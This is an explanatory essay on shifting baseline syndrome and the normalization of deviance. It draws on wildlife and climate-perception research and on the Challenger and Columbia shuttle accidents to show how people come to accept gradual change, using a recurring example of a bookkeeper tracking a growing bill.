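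Personal amnesia was much less common. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), only a few participants had a good idea of how common the birds were now but remembered no change. Their answers are hard to interpret, because someone who had only recently taken an interest in birds might answer the same way without having forgotten anything.

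Jones and colleagues also found that older people were more likely to see a need to conserve three declining species. According to Anthropocene Magazine, these were the house sparrow, the cuckoo and the tree pipit, and older people also had a more accurate idea of the sparrow's and the pipit's decline. That fits the theory that people who don't know about a loss care less about reversing it. But older people may support conservation more for other reasons, so the evidence that knowledge affects support is weaker than the evidence that older people know more.

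#### A result that goes the other way

If shifting baselines lead to weak conservation targets, they should affect the judgment of the people who set those targets. Jones, Turvey and Papworth looked for this effect among managers of UK nature reserves in *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers* (2021). They asked managers about bird populations and tested whether experience affected their views of a species' current abundance, its maximum abundance and the target to aim for.

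Experience had no significant effect on any of the three. A larger sample might have detected an effect, but the researchers calculated that it would be too small to matter much in practice. The priority managers gave to some species did vary with experience. Only one of the six showed a pattern that suggested generational amnesia, and it took the form of "lifting baselines", in which a species recovers and newer people don't know how scarce it used to be.

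This study is the closest to delegated work, since reserve managers look after something on behalf of others and hand it on to successors. It suggests that the baseline need not shift when staff change. This may be because managers can consult counts and plans, so they rely less on memory than fishers or the public do, but the study did not establish this.

However, comparing experienced managers with new ones can reveal only where their baselines differ, not a shifted baseline that they all share. Soga and Gaston give the example of the Dogger Bank, a shallow area of the North Sea. Historical records show that people were already affecting it before the 16th century and that its fish have declined over a long period, yet its conservation targets relied only on present-day data. A veteran and a newcomer working from those targets would agree with each other because both would be using the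 already depleted fish stocks as their baseline.

### Causes and remedies

Soga and Gaston trace shifting baseline syndrome to three causes. The most basic is a lack of historical data. Most European schemes for monitoring wildlife began late in the 20th century, when human impacts were already more than half their present level. The other two are that people spend less time in nature and know less about it, so they are worse at recognizing changes even when they are outdoors.

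They propose four remedies:

- restoring natural environments, so that people can see something closer to the earlier state
- collecting more data, including reconstructions of the past from old records
- giving people more direct experience of nature
- teaching people about wildlife and about how it used to be

The remedy of keeping data applies most directly to spending, which is usually recorded already. But Soga and Gaston concede that even very good evidence has not always convinced people about environmental trends.

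Some people also come to prefer the state they are used to. Soga and Gaston cite research in Arizona, where keeping fire out of pine forests for a century had made them much denser. People living near the forests were less likely than others to support thinning them. The researchers inferred that these residents were used to dense forest and had trouble seeing a heavily thinned one as healthy. If so, telling the residents what the forest used to look like might not change their minds, because their idea of a healthy forest has changed too.

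It is uncertain how much harm the syndrome does. Soga and Gaston argue that it reinforces itself, because people who accept a degraded environment do less to protect it, and the next generation then starts from a worse position. But they knew of no quantitative analysis of whether it had led policymakers to set lower goals, and they say very little is known about how strong these feedback loops are. Five years later, Alleway and colleagues still found little empirical evidence on why whole groups' baselines shift without anyone noticing, which is the part of the idea that "syndrome" refers to. The best-supported claim is the narrower one that younger people often know less about past conditions than older people do.

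### Choosing a baseline

A recent baseline isn't always a mistake. Alleway and colleagues point out that anyone measuring change has to start somewhere, and often chooses the starting point for practical reasons. They see a problem when people choose it badly, for example by defaulting to their own experience and so discounting everything before it.

The oldest baseline isn't automatically the best, either. Alleway and colleagues criticize the search for "pristine" nature without people, because people have managed many landscapes for thousands of years. Colonial powers used the idea of pristine land to justify taking it from Indigenous communities. Soga and Gaston agree that there is no single correct baseline for conservation. History can show how much has changed, but people still have to decide which state they want.

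What history can do is put an earlier state back among the options. Alleway and colleagues give several examples:

- **Snapper in eastern Australia.** Researchers found evidence of persistent fishing before the existing baseline. Fisheries scientists then reconstructed catches from up to 60 years earlier and added historical catch rates to their model of the stock.
- **Baltic cod.** Researchers estimated stocks from before the Second World War, when there were more cod, and managers gained a longer period from which to judge how much fishing the stock could sustain.
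- **Oyster reefs in southern Australia.** The reefs had disappeared so completely that people no longer knew how extensive they had been. Historical research helped to make the case for restoring them, and Alleway and colleagues expected more than 40 shellfish reef projects across five states by 2023.

In all three cases the researchers did not need a living witness, because someone had left records that others could find and use.

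### What a successor inherits

Delegated work changes hands too, and a successor usually inherits the current state without the history. Suppose the $200 bill from the first section has grown by 2% a month to $322 when a new bookkeeper takes over in month 24. The bookkeeper uses the first bill they see as a fixed baseline and reacts when a bill is 10% above it, which happens in month 29, at $355. They will then look for the cause of a $33 increase, and if they bring spending back to $322, they may think they have solved the problem.

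Faster turnover makes this worse. If a new bookkeeper took over every four months and did the same, none would see the bill rise by more than about 8%, and nobody would react however large it became.

Giving a successor the original $200 figure would let them calculate the increase, but they also need to know the reasons for it. A bookkeeper who finds a two-year-old limit of $200 and a current bill of $322 can't tell whether the owner approved the difference. If the owner recorded each increase they approved and why, the bookkeeper can subtract those increases and ask about the rest.

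## How quickly unusual weather comes to seem normal

A bookkeeper who stays in the job for years can also stop comparing new bills with the original one, if their idea of a normal bill keeps following the recent ones. The speed of such a shift is hard to measure because people rarely say what they consider normal. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues inferred it from when people in the United States mentioned the weather on Twitter. They estimate that people judge temperatures against those of two to eight years earlier, so this baseline moves much faster than one that changes only with each new generation.

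### Tweets as a measure of surprise

The researchers collected 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million people posted between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted a tweet as about the weather if it contained a word from a set list, and checked 6,000 tweets by hand to see how well this method worked. Then they compared the number of weather tweets in each county each week with local temperatures going back to 1981.

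The fixed baseline was the average temperature for 1981 to 1990. Temperatures had since changed by different amounts in different counties and at different times of year. If people's sense of normal never changed, a week 3°C colder than the baseline would draw as much comment in a county that had been that cold at the same time of year for several years as in one where the cold was new.

The statistical model uses this week's departure from the 1980s average temperature, and the same week's departure in each of the previous 15 years, to predict the logarithm of the number of weather tweets. It controls for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users, as well as lasting differences between counties, each state's usual seasons and anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

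In the coldest quarter of the data, unusual cold prompted more tweets, but the increase was smaller where the same weeks had been cold two to eight years earlier. After more than five cold years in a row, a week 3°C below the 1980s average was no longer remarkable. People seemed to get used to hot, humid weeks even faster, although those estimates are less precise. When the researchers included dry heat, the effect shrank and the margins of error grew, so the evidence is stronger for cold than for heat.

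The five-year figure comes from comparing places with different weather histories, not from following the same people over time. The tweets cover less than three years. The model treats someone who moved to a county last month as if they had lived through all its recent winters.

### The felt anomaly and the measured one

Moore and colleagues turned their estimates into a formula for the temperature that people treat as normal:

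normal = *w*₂*T*₂ + *w*₃*T*₃ + … + *w*₈*T*₈

*T*₂ is the temperature at the same time of year two years ago, *T*₃ three years ago, and so on. The weights *w* add up to 1 and are largest for years two to four. Each weight is the estimated effect of that year's weather in dampening today's reaction, divided by the total for all seven years. The researchers counted only years that had this dampening effect, which excluded the most recent year.

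Suppose a place warms by 0.05°C every year. For illustration, suppose also that the temperatures two, three and four years ago each get a weight of 20% in people's baseline for "normal", and those five to eight years ago get 10% each. The baseline is then 4.4 years old on average, so the present is always 4.4 × 0.05 = 0.22°C warmer than "normal".

| Years since the warming began | Anomaly from the original temperature | Anomaly from the moving baseline |
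|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5°C | 0.22°C |
| 30 | 1.5°C | 0.22°C |
| 50 | 2.5°C | 0.22°C |

Different weights would change the values in the last column, but the column would still be flat. The felt anomaly would be 0.10°C with all the weight on year two and 0.40°C with all of it on year eight. Ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide either one.

Moore and colleagues applied their own weights to 40 simulations of the US climate up to 2100 under very high emissions. The warming was very large relative to a fixed baseline, but only slightly above zero relative to the moving one. In 26% of years on average, the temperature was below what people would have expected. Moore and colleagues assumed that people will keep adjusting for the rest of the century as they did between 2014 and 2016.

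Climate Central (2019), a climate news organization, used the same weights to explain why Americans had found the previous winter so cold. It reported that people in 159 of 239 places "perceived more cold weeks than this winter actually had", using the winters of 1880 to 1929 as the historical standard. But it calculated those perceptions from the model instead of surveying people, so the result doesn't test the estimate.

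How fast a baseline for spending would move is uncertain. The Twitter data can't show whether elapsed time or the number of repetitions matters, because each week of the year comes once a year, so two to eight years of weather are also two to eight repetitions. If elapsed time matters, an owner would compare today's bill with bills at least two years old and would easily notice growth of 2% a month. If repetitions matter, the owner would compare it with bills from two to eight months ago. At the same growth rate, and with the illustrative weights above, today's bill would then always look about 9% too high, just short of the 10% at which the owner in the first section reacts.

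### Remarking on the weather and being affected by it

People might stop tweeting about cold weeks because they have adapted, for instance by buying better coats, and the cold no longer bothers them. Or the cold may bother them as much as ever but no longer surprise them. Moore and colleagues tried to distinguish these two explanations by measuring mood. They took the tweets that didn't mention the weather and used two standard methods to score their wording as positive or negative.

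People's wording became more negative in unusually cold weeks when conditions were cold, and in unusually hot weeks when conditions were hot and humid. After five to ten years of such weather, their wording was still more negative, though they had long since stopped commenting on the weather. The researchers call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the apocryphal frog that stays in slowly heating water until it dies.

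The wording of tweets is a crude measure of mood, and failing to find adaptation doesn't prove there was none. But *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* cites research on suicide rates and emergency department visits that also points to a lack of adaptation to rising temperatures. *Adaptation cannot keep pace with projected temperature increase* allows for more adjustment, because in its model the same 30°C day can affect people's well-being differently depending on earlier temperatures. Even so, as its title indicates, the adjustment falls short of projected warming.

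The evidence that people stop perceiving the change is weaker, because a tweet shows only what someone thought worth saying. A person who has stopped tweeting about mild winters may not have noticed any change, or may know that winters used to be colder and consider it old news. In UCAR's *Tweets show how we normalize a changing climate*, Flavio Lehner, one of the researchers, says that people adjust their expectations "almost as quickly as the warming itself". That is a plausible reading of the tweets, but the study inferred people's expectations from their comments.

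Surveys that ask people directly about changes in the weather have had mixed results. In a survey of Floridians that Grace Liu and colleagues cite in their work on climate charts, many people could not detect temperature increases over five years, and their beliefs and politics shaped their sense of risk more than the temperatures did. People can do better over longer periods. *Do pastoral and agro-pastoral perceptions align with observed climate extremes?* compared the views of 198 herders in a mountain range in Pakistan with weather records from 1980 to 2022. The herders were broadly right about heat, cold spells, rain and floods, but 60% of them thought dry spells had increased, while the records showed no significant change. *On people's perceptions of climate change and its impacts in a hotspot* found that most people in one zone correctly noticed winters becoming less cold, while people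 higher up thought winters had become colder, which partly contradicted the records.

Herders depend on the weather for a living, and the researchers asked them about trends, which may be why their answers showed knowledge that a count of their spontaneous remarks would have missed. If the Twitter findings on mood also apply to spending, an owner who has stopped commenting on a growing bill may still feel the extra cost.

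### Asking whether the lake froze

As an undergraduate at Princeton, Liu looked for signs of climate change in the town, which had escaped the worst floods, fires and droughts. She learned from long-term residents and old newspapers that people used to skate on the local lake far more often, according to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, her research group's account of the project. The lake had not frozen over for several years in a row. Residents who might have overlooked a slow rise in temperature felt the loss of skating.

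In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether a yes-or-no record makes a slow trend easier to see. They told 799 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters and showed each person one chart covering 1939 to 2019. Some saw the average temperature each winter, and others saw only whether the town's lake had frozen. They generated the charts in pairs with equally strong trends. After excluding people who failed an attention check or barely looked at the chart, they had 766 sets of ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

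| Question | Saw temperatures | Saw whether the lake froze |
|---|---|---|
| How much has climate change affected the town? | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| How much has the temperature changed? | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| How much has the frequency of freezing changed? | 6.4 | 7.5 |

People who were shown no temperatures perceived a larger change in temperature than people who were shown them. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a moderate effect on the first question, with the two averages 0.40 standard deviations apart (Cohen's *d*; 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). The team found the effect again with 440 new participants, and in a further experiment with 301 people where a trend line made the rise in temperature explicit.

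They also used records from five real lakes, and 235 people gave usable answers. The average rating of climate change's impact was 7.76 for the freezing charts and 6.71 for the temperature charts. This comparison is less fair than the first, because the researchers picked the lakes with the strongest freezing trends and then looked up temperatures for the same places. The freezing charts may have received higher ratings because their trends were stronger.

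### The illusion of a sudden break

Liu and colleagues think that the yes-or-no charts have more impact partly because people see a sudden break in them. In a second experiment with 392 people, 73% of those who saw a freezing chart reported a point at which the pattern changed, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The freezing group also agreed more closely on the year of the change. The researchers had generated all the data with a constant rate of change, so it contained no such break. But the question asked about any "pronounced deviation from the typical pattern", which could include one freak winter.

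To explain the illusion, the researchers built a statistical model that calculates, for each year, how likely it is that the data before and after it came from two different distributions. For temperatures, each distribution has an average and a spread, and a gradual rise can pass for ordinary variation within that spread. For a yes-or-no record, each distribution has only a probability of freezing, so a run of unfrozen years tends to register as a change in that probability. As expected, the model's estimates clustered more tightly around particular years for the freezing data than for temperatures. But the model can't represent a steady trend, so it can't show that a break describes the data better than a trend would.

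The illusion probably isn't the main reason for the higher ratings. People who reported a break rated the impact higher than those who didn't, by about 0.7 points in the temperature group and 1 point in the freezing group. But the share who reported a break was only 17 percentage points higher in the freezing group. That would raise the group's average rating by less than 0.2 points, and the difference between the groups was nearly 0.8. The illusion may account for more than 0.2 points, because a yes-or-no question about breaks doesn't measure how dramatic each break looked.

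Liu and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no charts may also take less effort to read, and that people may care more about skating than about temperature. In a further experiment with 200 people, they replaced "Froze" and "Did not freeze" with "Below 29°F" and "Above 29°F". The emotional wording made some difference when the trend was unclear, but both versions had a similar impact when it was clear, so the idea could also work for less emotional subjects such as budgets.

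### What a yes-or-no record hides

Rachit Dubey, who worked on the study with Liu, defended the charts in Grist, an environmental magazine: "We are not hoodwinking people." The charts are accurate, but many people drew a false conclusion from them. There is also no correct answer to how much climate change has affected an imaginary town, so a higher rating isn't necessarily a better one.

An owner could make a similar record by marking each month as over or under $250. The $200 bill that grows by 2% a month would be marked "under" for 11 months and "over" from the 12th month on. That change would at least prompt the owner to look, but they would find nothing the agent did differently in month 12, because the bill had grown at the same rate all along. The record would also look the same in month 24, when the bill is $322, as in month 12, when it is $254. The limit has to stay fixed, like the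 temperature at which a lake freezes.

Liu and colleagues showed both groups 80 years of data in one sitting. They point out that in life people see the data a little at a time, and ask whether people would also get used to a lake that had stopped freezing. Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that yes-or-no events do affect people's perceptions, but only slightly. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* matched a US survey with local weather in 2022. Whether a day sets a record is a yes-or-no fact that people can't feel, and it depends on a comparison with every earlier year on file. Each record day made people more likely to think that excessive heat was getting worse, even after accounting for average temperatures and the number of very hot days. Among the 1,605 respondents, though, one such day moved the average answer by less than 0.01 on a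 five-point scale.

Simplifying a chart can also backfire. *Know Your Stripes?* (Dawson, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested "climate stripes", a row of coloured bars ranging from blue for cold years to red for hot ones, usually with no dates or temperatures. The unlabelled stripes didn't improve people's estimates of how much the world had warmed or increase their sense of risk, and people who saw them were less willing to act than people who saw no chart. Adding dates and temperatures made the estimates more accurate. The study didn't test yes-or-no charts, since stripes show many shades, but its results are a reason for an owner to keep the dollar amounts next to the "over" and "under" marks.

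## The space shuttle and the normalization of deviance

An owner with every bill on file can still overpay if they keep raising the amount they will accept. For four years, engineers at NASA and one of its contractors recorded and measured damage to the seals in the space shuttle's boosters and looked for its causes, and their managers kept deciding that it was safe to fly again. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

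Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in her 1996 book on the accident. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) summarizes her view that such departures gradually become acceptable because nobody sees them cause harm. Writers on medicine, aviation and oil drilling have since adopted the term, and so have some writers on AI agents.

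### What the seals had to do

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each shuttle off the ground. The company Morton Thiokol built their motors for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed them. Each motor was a stack of four steel cases, which workers joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, each 0.28 inches (7 mm) thick, ran around each of these "field joints" to keep the burning gas in. A second type of joint, with its own pair of rings, connected the motor to its nozzle.

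The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) describes how a joint was supposed to seal. Putty shielded the rings from the heat. At ignition, the rising pressure would push the putty inwards and compress the air behind it, and the air would force the first ring, the primary, into the gap between the steel parts. If the primary failed, the secondary ring would seal the gap. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original standard allowed no damage to them.

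Doubts about the joint arose before the shuttle first flew. In a 1977 test, engineers filled a motor case with water at high pressure and found that the joint opened slightly when it should have closed. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, thought it could make the joint leak, and wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In 1978 and 1979, he drafted two more memos for his manager to sign, and the Commission found no reply to either.

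NASA's rules required a backup for a part like this joint. In 1980 NASA classified the joint as having one, although it acknowledged in the same document that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would still seal once the joint had opened. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup could fail and changed the classification. The joint no longer met the rule, so NASA headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle program at the time, told the Commission he had assumed that both rings would work in most cases. Some documents still described the joint as having a backup long after the change.

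### Four years of accepted damage

Vaughan describes a cycle that kept repeating in these years. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as a burnt ring, analysed it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. This conclusion became the standard for judging later damage. The shuttle then flew and came back safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis.

The Commission's history of the joint contains four findings that show the cycle at work, although the first passed with hardly any analysis.

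| Flight | What inspectors found | How NASA and Thiokol dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring in a field joint | Nobody raised it at the readiness reviews for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion of primary rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint | They calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a laboratory test |
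| January 1985 | Soot had blown past primary rings, and heat had affected a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and the secondary had lost 0.032 inches | They blamed a weak leak test and made the test stronger |

The 1984 calculation made the biggest difference. Erosion had been a surprise until then, but the calculation gave a figure for how much to expect, and anything below it counted as normal. NASA approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

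How safe this looked depended on which figures people compared. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the Commission that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, while the worst erosion in a field joint had been 0.053 inches, a margin of more than two to one. Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, reminded him that the earlier flight reviews had relied on the other pair of figures, 0.090 and 0.095 inches, which leave a margin of about 5%.

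On the April 1985 flight, a ring eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum. Mulloy said the maximum applied only to a ring that had sealed, and this one never had. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joint too.

The leak test was also causing damage. Technicians pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed, and at higher pressures the air could blow holes in the putty, which later let jets of hot gas reach the primary ring. Thiokol and NASA knew this but wanted the higher pressure because at lower pressures the putty could hide a leaking ring. The Commission's table lists field joint damage on one of the first nine flights and, after the pressure went up, on six of the next fifteen.

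The deepest erosion found in a field joint was the first, in 1981, so the damage did not grow steadily like a bill that rises 2% a month. Damage became more frequent on later flights and took new forms, some of which alarmed even people who had seen all the rest. People changed the standard for acceptable damage with each finding, even when the change was large.

In July 1985 Mulloy placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, a formal hold that required managers to deal with the seal problem before each flight, and then waived it six times in a row. In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although it was still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why he had recommended this, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he rejected the request, but that staff mistakenly marked the problem as closed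 on 23 January 1986. Challenger took off five days later with no record of either a constraint or a waiver. This is like an owner overriding a written limit of $250 every month for half a year, and someone then deleting the limit to stop the reminders.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to around 20°F (−7°C) overnight. The Commission's account of that evening comes largely from the testimony of people on a conference call between Thiokol in Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida.

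The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that cold made the rubber stiff and slow to seal. He compared using cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C) in January 1985, had left thick black soot between the rings. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

Someone on the call objected that a flight at 75°F had also left soot between its rings. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left much more, but he couldn't quantify his concern when NASA asked him to. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the new data did not change the existing case for flying.

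Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw they weren't persuading anyone. Jerry Mason, the senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation. Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

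Nobody told the officials in charge of the launch about any of this. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, testified that he had decided not to take the matter to the next level of management.

Even the engineers' proposed limit reflected a standard that had loosened. Thiokol chose 53°F because it was the temperature of the coldest launch the shuttle had survived, although that flight had caused some of the worst joint damage on record. Under the original standard of no damage, that flight would have been a reason to stop.

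### The flights missing from the chart

The soot on the 75°F flight was a persuasive objection because, according to the Commission, the managers considered the temperatures only of flights with damaged rings. There were seven such flights if we count the field joints, four at 63°F (17°C) or below and three at 70°F (21°C) or above, so damage seemed to happen at any temperature.

The pattern appears when the undamaged flights go back in.

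| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Damage in a field joint | No known damage in a field joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 | 17 |

Every cold flight had damage, compared with three of the twenty warm ones. The calculated temperature of Challenger's joint was 31°F (−1°C), 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

These counts make the pattern look a little cleaner than it was. The 17 flights in the last column include one whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. The table also leaves out the nozzle joints, where the Commission's records show damage on seven more of the warm flights. When both kinds of joint are counted, there was damage on all four cold flights and on ten of the nineteen warm flights that inspectors could examine.

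All four cold flights took place after NASA had raised the pressure of its leak test, which further complicates the comparison. But the contrast remains among the fifteen flights after that change, when field joints had damage on all four cold flights and two of the eleven warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights falling among the six damaged ones would be about 1 in 90. That figure somewhat overstates the case, because the Commission drew its line between warm and cold after seeing the data. Extracts from the Commission's report in the Los Angeles Times (1986) show a similar result by air temperature, with damage on 4 of 21 launches at 61°F or above and on every launch below that.

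A bench test that Thiokol reported in June 1985 also gave a physical reason to expect the pattern. Engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as the joint did at ignition. At 100°F the ring kept touching the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

Neither the flights nor the bench test could show that the seal would fail at 31°F. All four cold flights had returned safely, and the lowest temperature in the data was far above the forecast. But the full chart would have shown that the 75°F flight did not refute Boisjoly's argument.

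### What people saw and what they accepted

This was much more a change of standard than a failure to notice. Engineers inspected the boosters after each flight, measured the damage and wrote it down. One member of the Commission asked Mulloy whether he had raised his limit for acceptable erosion as the erosion got worse, and Mulloy agreed that he had. Another member, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the decisions to Russian roulette and said people lowered their standards "because we got away with it last time".

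NASA's tracking system encouraged this. Reviewers concentrated on damage outside the "data base", their term for earlier experience. Each new kind of damage then became part of the data base, so the next case like it needed only a brief review. This moving baseline is especially lenient because it is set at the worst case so far and never comes down. One large bill raises an average of past bills only part of the way to the new amount, but it raises a baseline of this kind all the way at once.

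Some people did fail to notice things. Nobody plotted all the flights by temperature, although the figures were available, and many senior people knew little about the seals. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes poor communication between the layers of NASA's administration, which Vaughan calls "structural secrecy", as compounding the problem. In February 1985, for example, an 18-page analysis that mentioned the effects of cold had been cut to one page by the time it reached the top-level review, and that page did not mention temperature.

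Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, told the Commission that if he had known in 1982 that the joint lacked a reliable backup, he would have insisted on starting a new design at once. He said this after the accident, so it is weak evidence of what he would have done. Still, someone who took no part in the earlier decisions has less reason to defend them.

### Columbia

Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle to a problem it had known about since the first flight. In January 2003, 81.7 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. As Columbia returned to Earth on 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven people on board.

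NASA's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding foam or other debris. SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster* reports that the engineers were disturbed when debris ruined more than 300 heat-resistant tiles on the first flight, in 1981. But the shuttle landed safely, and it kept doing so after later strikes. Technicians replaced the damaged tiles between flights, and foam strikes became a maintenance matter.

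The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) concludes that foam may have come off on every mission. The left bipod ramp, the part of the tank that shed the fatal piece, had lost foam on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. Sedlar and colleagues recount that NASA first classed foam loss as an "in-flight anomaly" but downgraded it to an "action item" a few months before the accident.

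The O-ring engineers had a calculation, though a poor one, to justify flying with damage, but Columbia's managers had less. The Board found "a pattern of acceptance" of foam problems without enough engineering to support it. According to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, NASA did not fully understand why foam came off the tank on almost all flights.

The Board's investigators were repeatedly struck by the parallels with Challenger, and they blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan wrote most of the Board's chapter comparing the two accidents, so the second accident is not independent support for her theory. The Board does add a second set of records showing that people knew about a departure from the rules and got used to it.

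### Were the managers to blame?

The Rogers Commission was harder on individuals than Vaughan was. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the Commission's view that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous. They did not tell senior officials or act quickly enough, and so failed to prevent a predictable accident. On this reading, the accident happened because a few people made bad decisions and kept them from others, not because anyone's sense of what was normal had changed.

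Others blame money and deadlines. NASA's selection officials chose Thiokol in 1973 mainly because it was the cheapest, and two officials told the Commission that headquarters approved the 1983 waiver so that the next shuttle could fly. The official who signed the waiver denied any connection. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* reports that the Columbia board also listed schedule pressure and years of tight budgets among the causes of the second accident.

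Witnesses disagreed about how much pressure mattered the night before the Challenger launch. Boisjoly told the Commission that he felt Thiokol's managers were "under a lot of pressure to launch". Mason said that Hardy's remark that he was "appalled" made little difference to him. Mason had an obvious reason to play down the pressure, and Boisjoly was inferring what the managers felt.

Pressure explains that night better than gradual acceptance does, because the engineers had not come to see a launch at 31°F as normal and their managers overruled them within half an hour. But gradual acceptance better explains the previous four years, when the people who approved flights worked for different organizations and had different interests. Boisjoly himself was among those who thought it reasonable to continue. He told the Commission that he had been comfortable flying "under normal circumstances",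 meaning in conditions similar to those of earlier flights. In July 1985, after the April flight had shown that a primary ring could fail completely, he began to warn of a catastrophe.

The explanations also overlap, since Vaughan counts financial and political pressure among the conditions that led NASA to accept more risk. They differ mainly on whether managers knew they were gambling or had stopped seeing it that way, and the forms the managers signed don't show which is true.

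### Near misses that look like successes

When a shuttle lands with a burnt seal, managers can treat the flight as a success or a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers tend to see such events as successes and so feel safer afterwards, even when the statistical risk has not changed.

They tested the idea with experiments in which people made decisions about risky operations. In one, two groups read the same data about failures, but only one group also read about earlier near misses. In a computer task, students entered a vehicle's operations day by day and could look up estimates of the damage to its wheels. They knew how their results would affect their pay. People who knew about near misses tended to take more risk, even though they had the same failure data as everyone else and so had no better statistical reason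 to do so.

The experiments test the theory with a comparison group, which accident reports can't provide. But they measure how people respond to a short description of near misses rather than to four years of burnt seals, and the students did not have to answer to a boss or a customer.

How people respond to a near miss also depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People became complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that hadn't happened, and more careful when they saw it as one that almost had. NASA could have interpreted the burnt rings either way, but mostly took the first view.

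A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If every flight had a 5% chance of disaster, there would still be a 29% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, the shuttle's record before the Challenger disaster. Only seven of those flights had damaged field joints. Even if such damage had a 20% chance of destroying a shuttle, there would have been about a 21% chance that all seven returned safely.

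Near misses may also go unreported. Sedlar and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Dillon, Tinsley and two colleagues counted the anomalies reported on each shuttle mission. Reports became less frequent in the years before each accident. The researchers think people had stopped reporting things they now saw as normal. But engineers fix problems as a program matures, which would also reduce reports. The O-rings and the foam show that NASA did stop treating some unsolved problems as anomalies, but we can't tell how many from the falling totals.

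### The accidents that never happened

Because we know the O-rings failed, every earlier decision about them looks like a mistake. The people making those decisions had to weigh the O-rings against everything else that could go wrong with a shuttle. To judge them fairly, we would need to know how many other parts had worried engineers just as much and never failed.

The charge of hindsight is partly wrong, because engineers had put their warnings in writing before the accident. Ray called the unchanged design unacceptable in 1977, four years before the first flight. In July 1985 Boisjoly predicted that if a field joint failed as the nozzle joint had, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". But investigators looked for these warnings because of the accident, and people rarely search the files of a successful program for warnings that came to nothing.

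The same problem affects research on the normalization of deviance in general. Researchers usually begin with an accident and then find rules that people had stopped following. But people break rules in safe organizations too. Sedlar and colleagues cite work on process safety in the oil and gas industry which found that shortcuts rarely lead to serious trouble and often help a company meet its targets. If most organizations tolerate some deviations, we should expect to find them before almost any accident, whether or not they caused it.

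NASA's managers made a similar error when they looked only at the temperatures of damaged flights, which hid a real link between cold and damage. Leaving out organizations where nothing went wrong could hide a link between accepted deviations and accidents, or create the appearance of one. We can't tell whether the link is real without including those organizations.

Little of the evidence reviewed by Sedlar and colleagues avoids this problem. They searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 different papers and kept 33 about safety in high-risk industries. Of those, 13 were conceptual articles, and most of the others started from accidents, incident reports or malpractice claims. A few looked at ordinary work, including one based on interviews with 28 people in aviation. The reviewers did not grade the papers' quality with a standard tool, because such tools don't suit conceptual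 articles and case studies. They call their findings preliminary.

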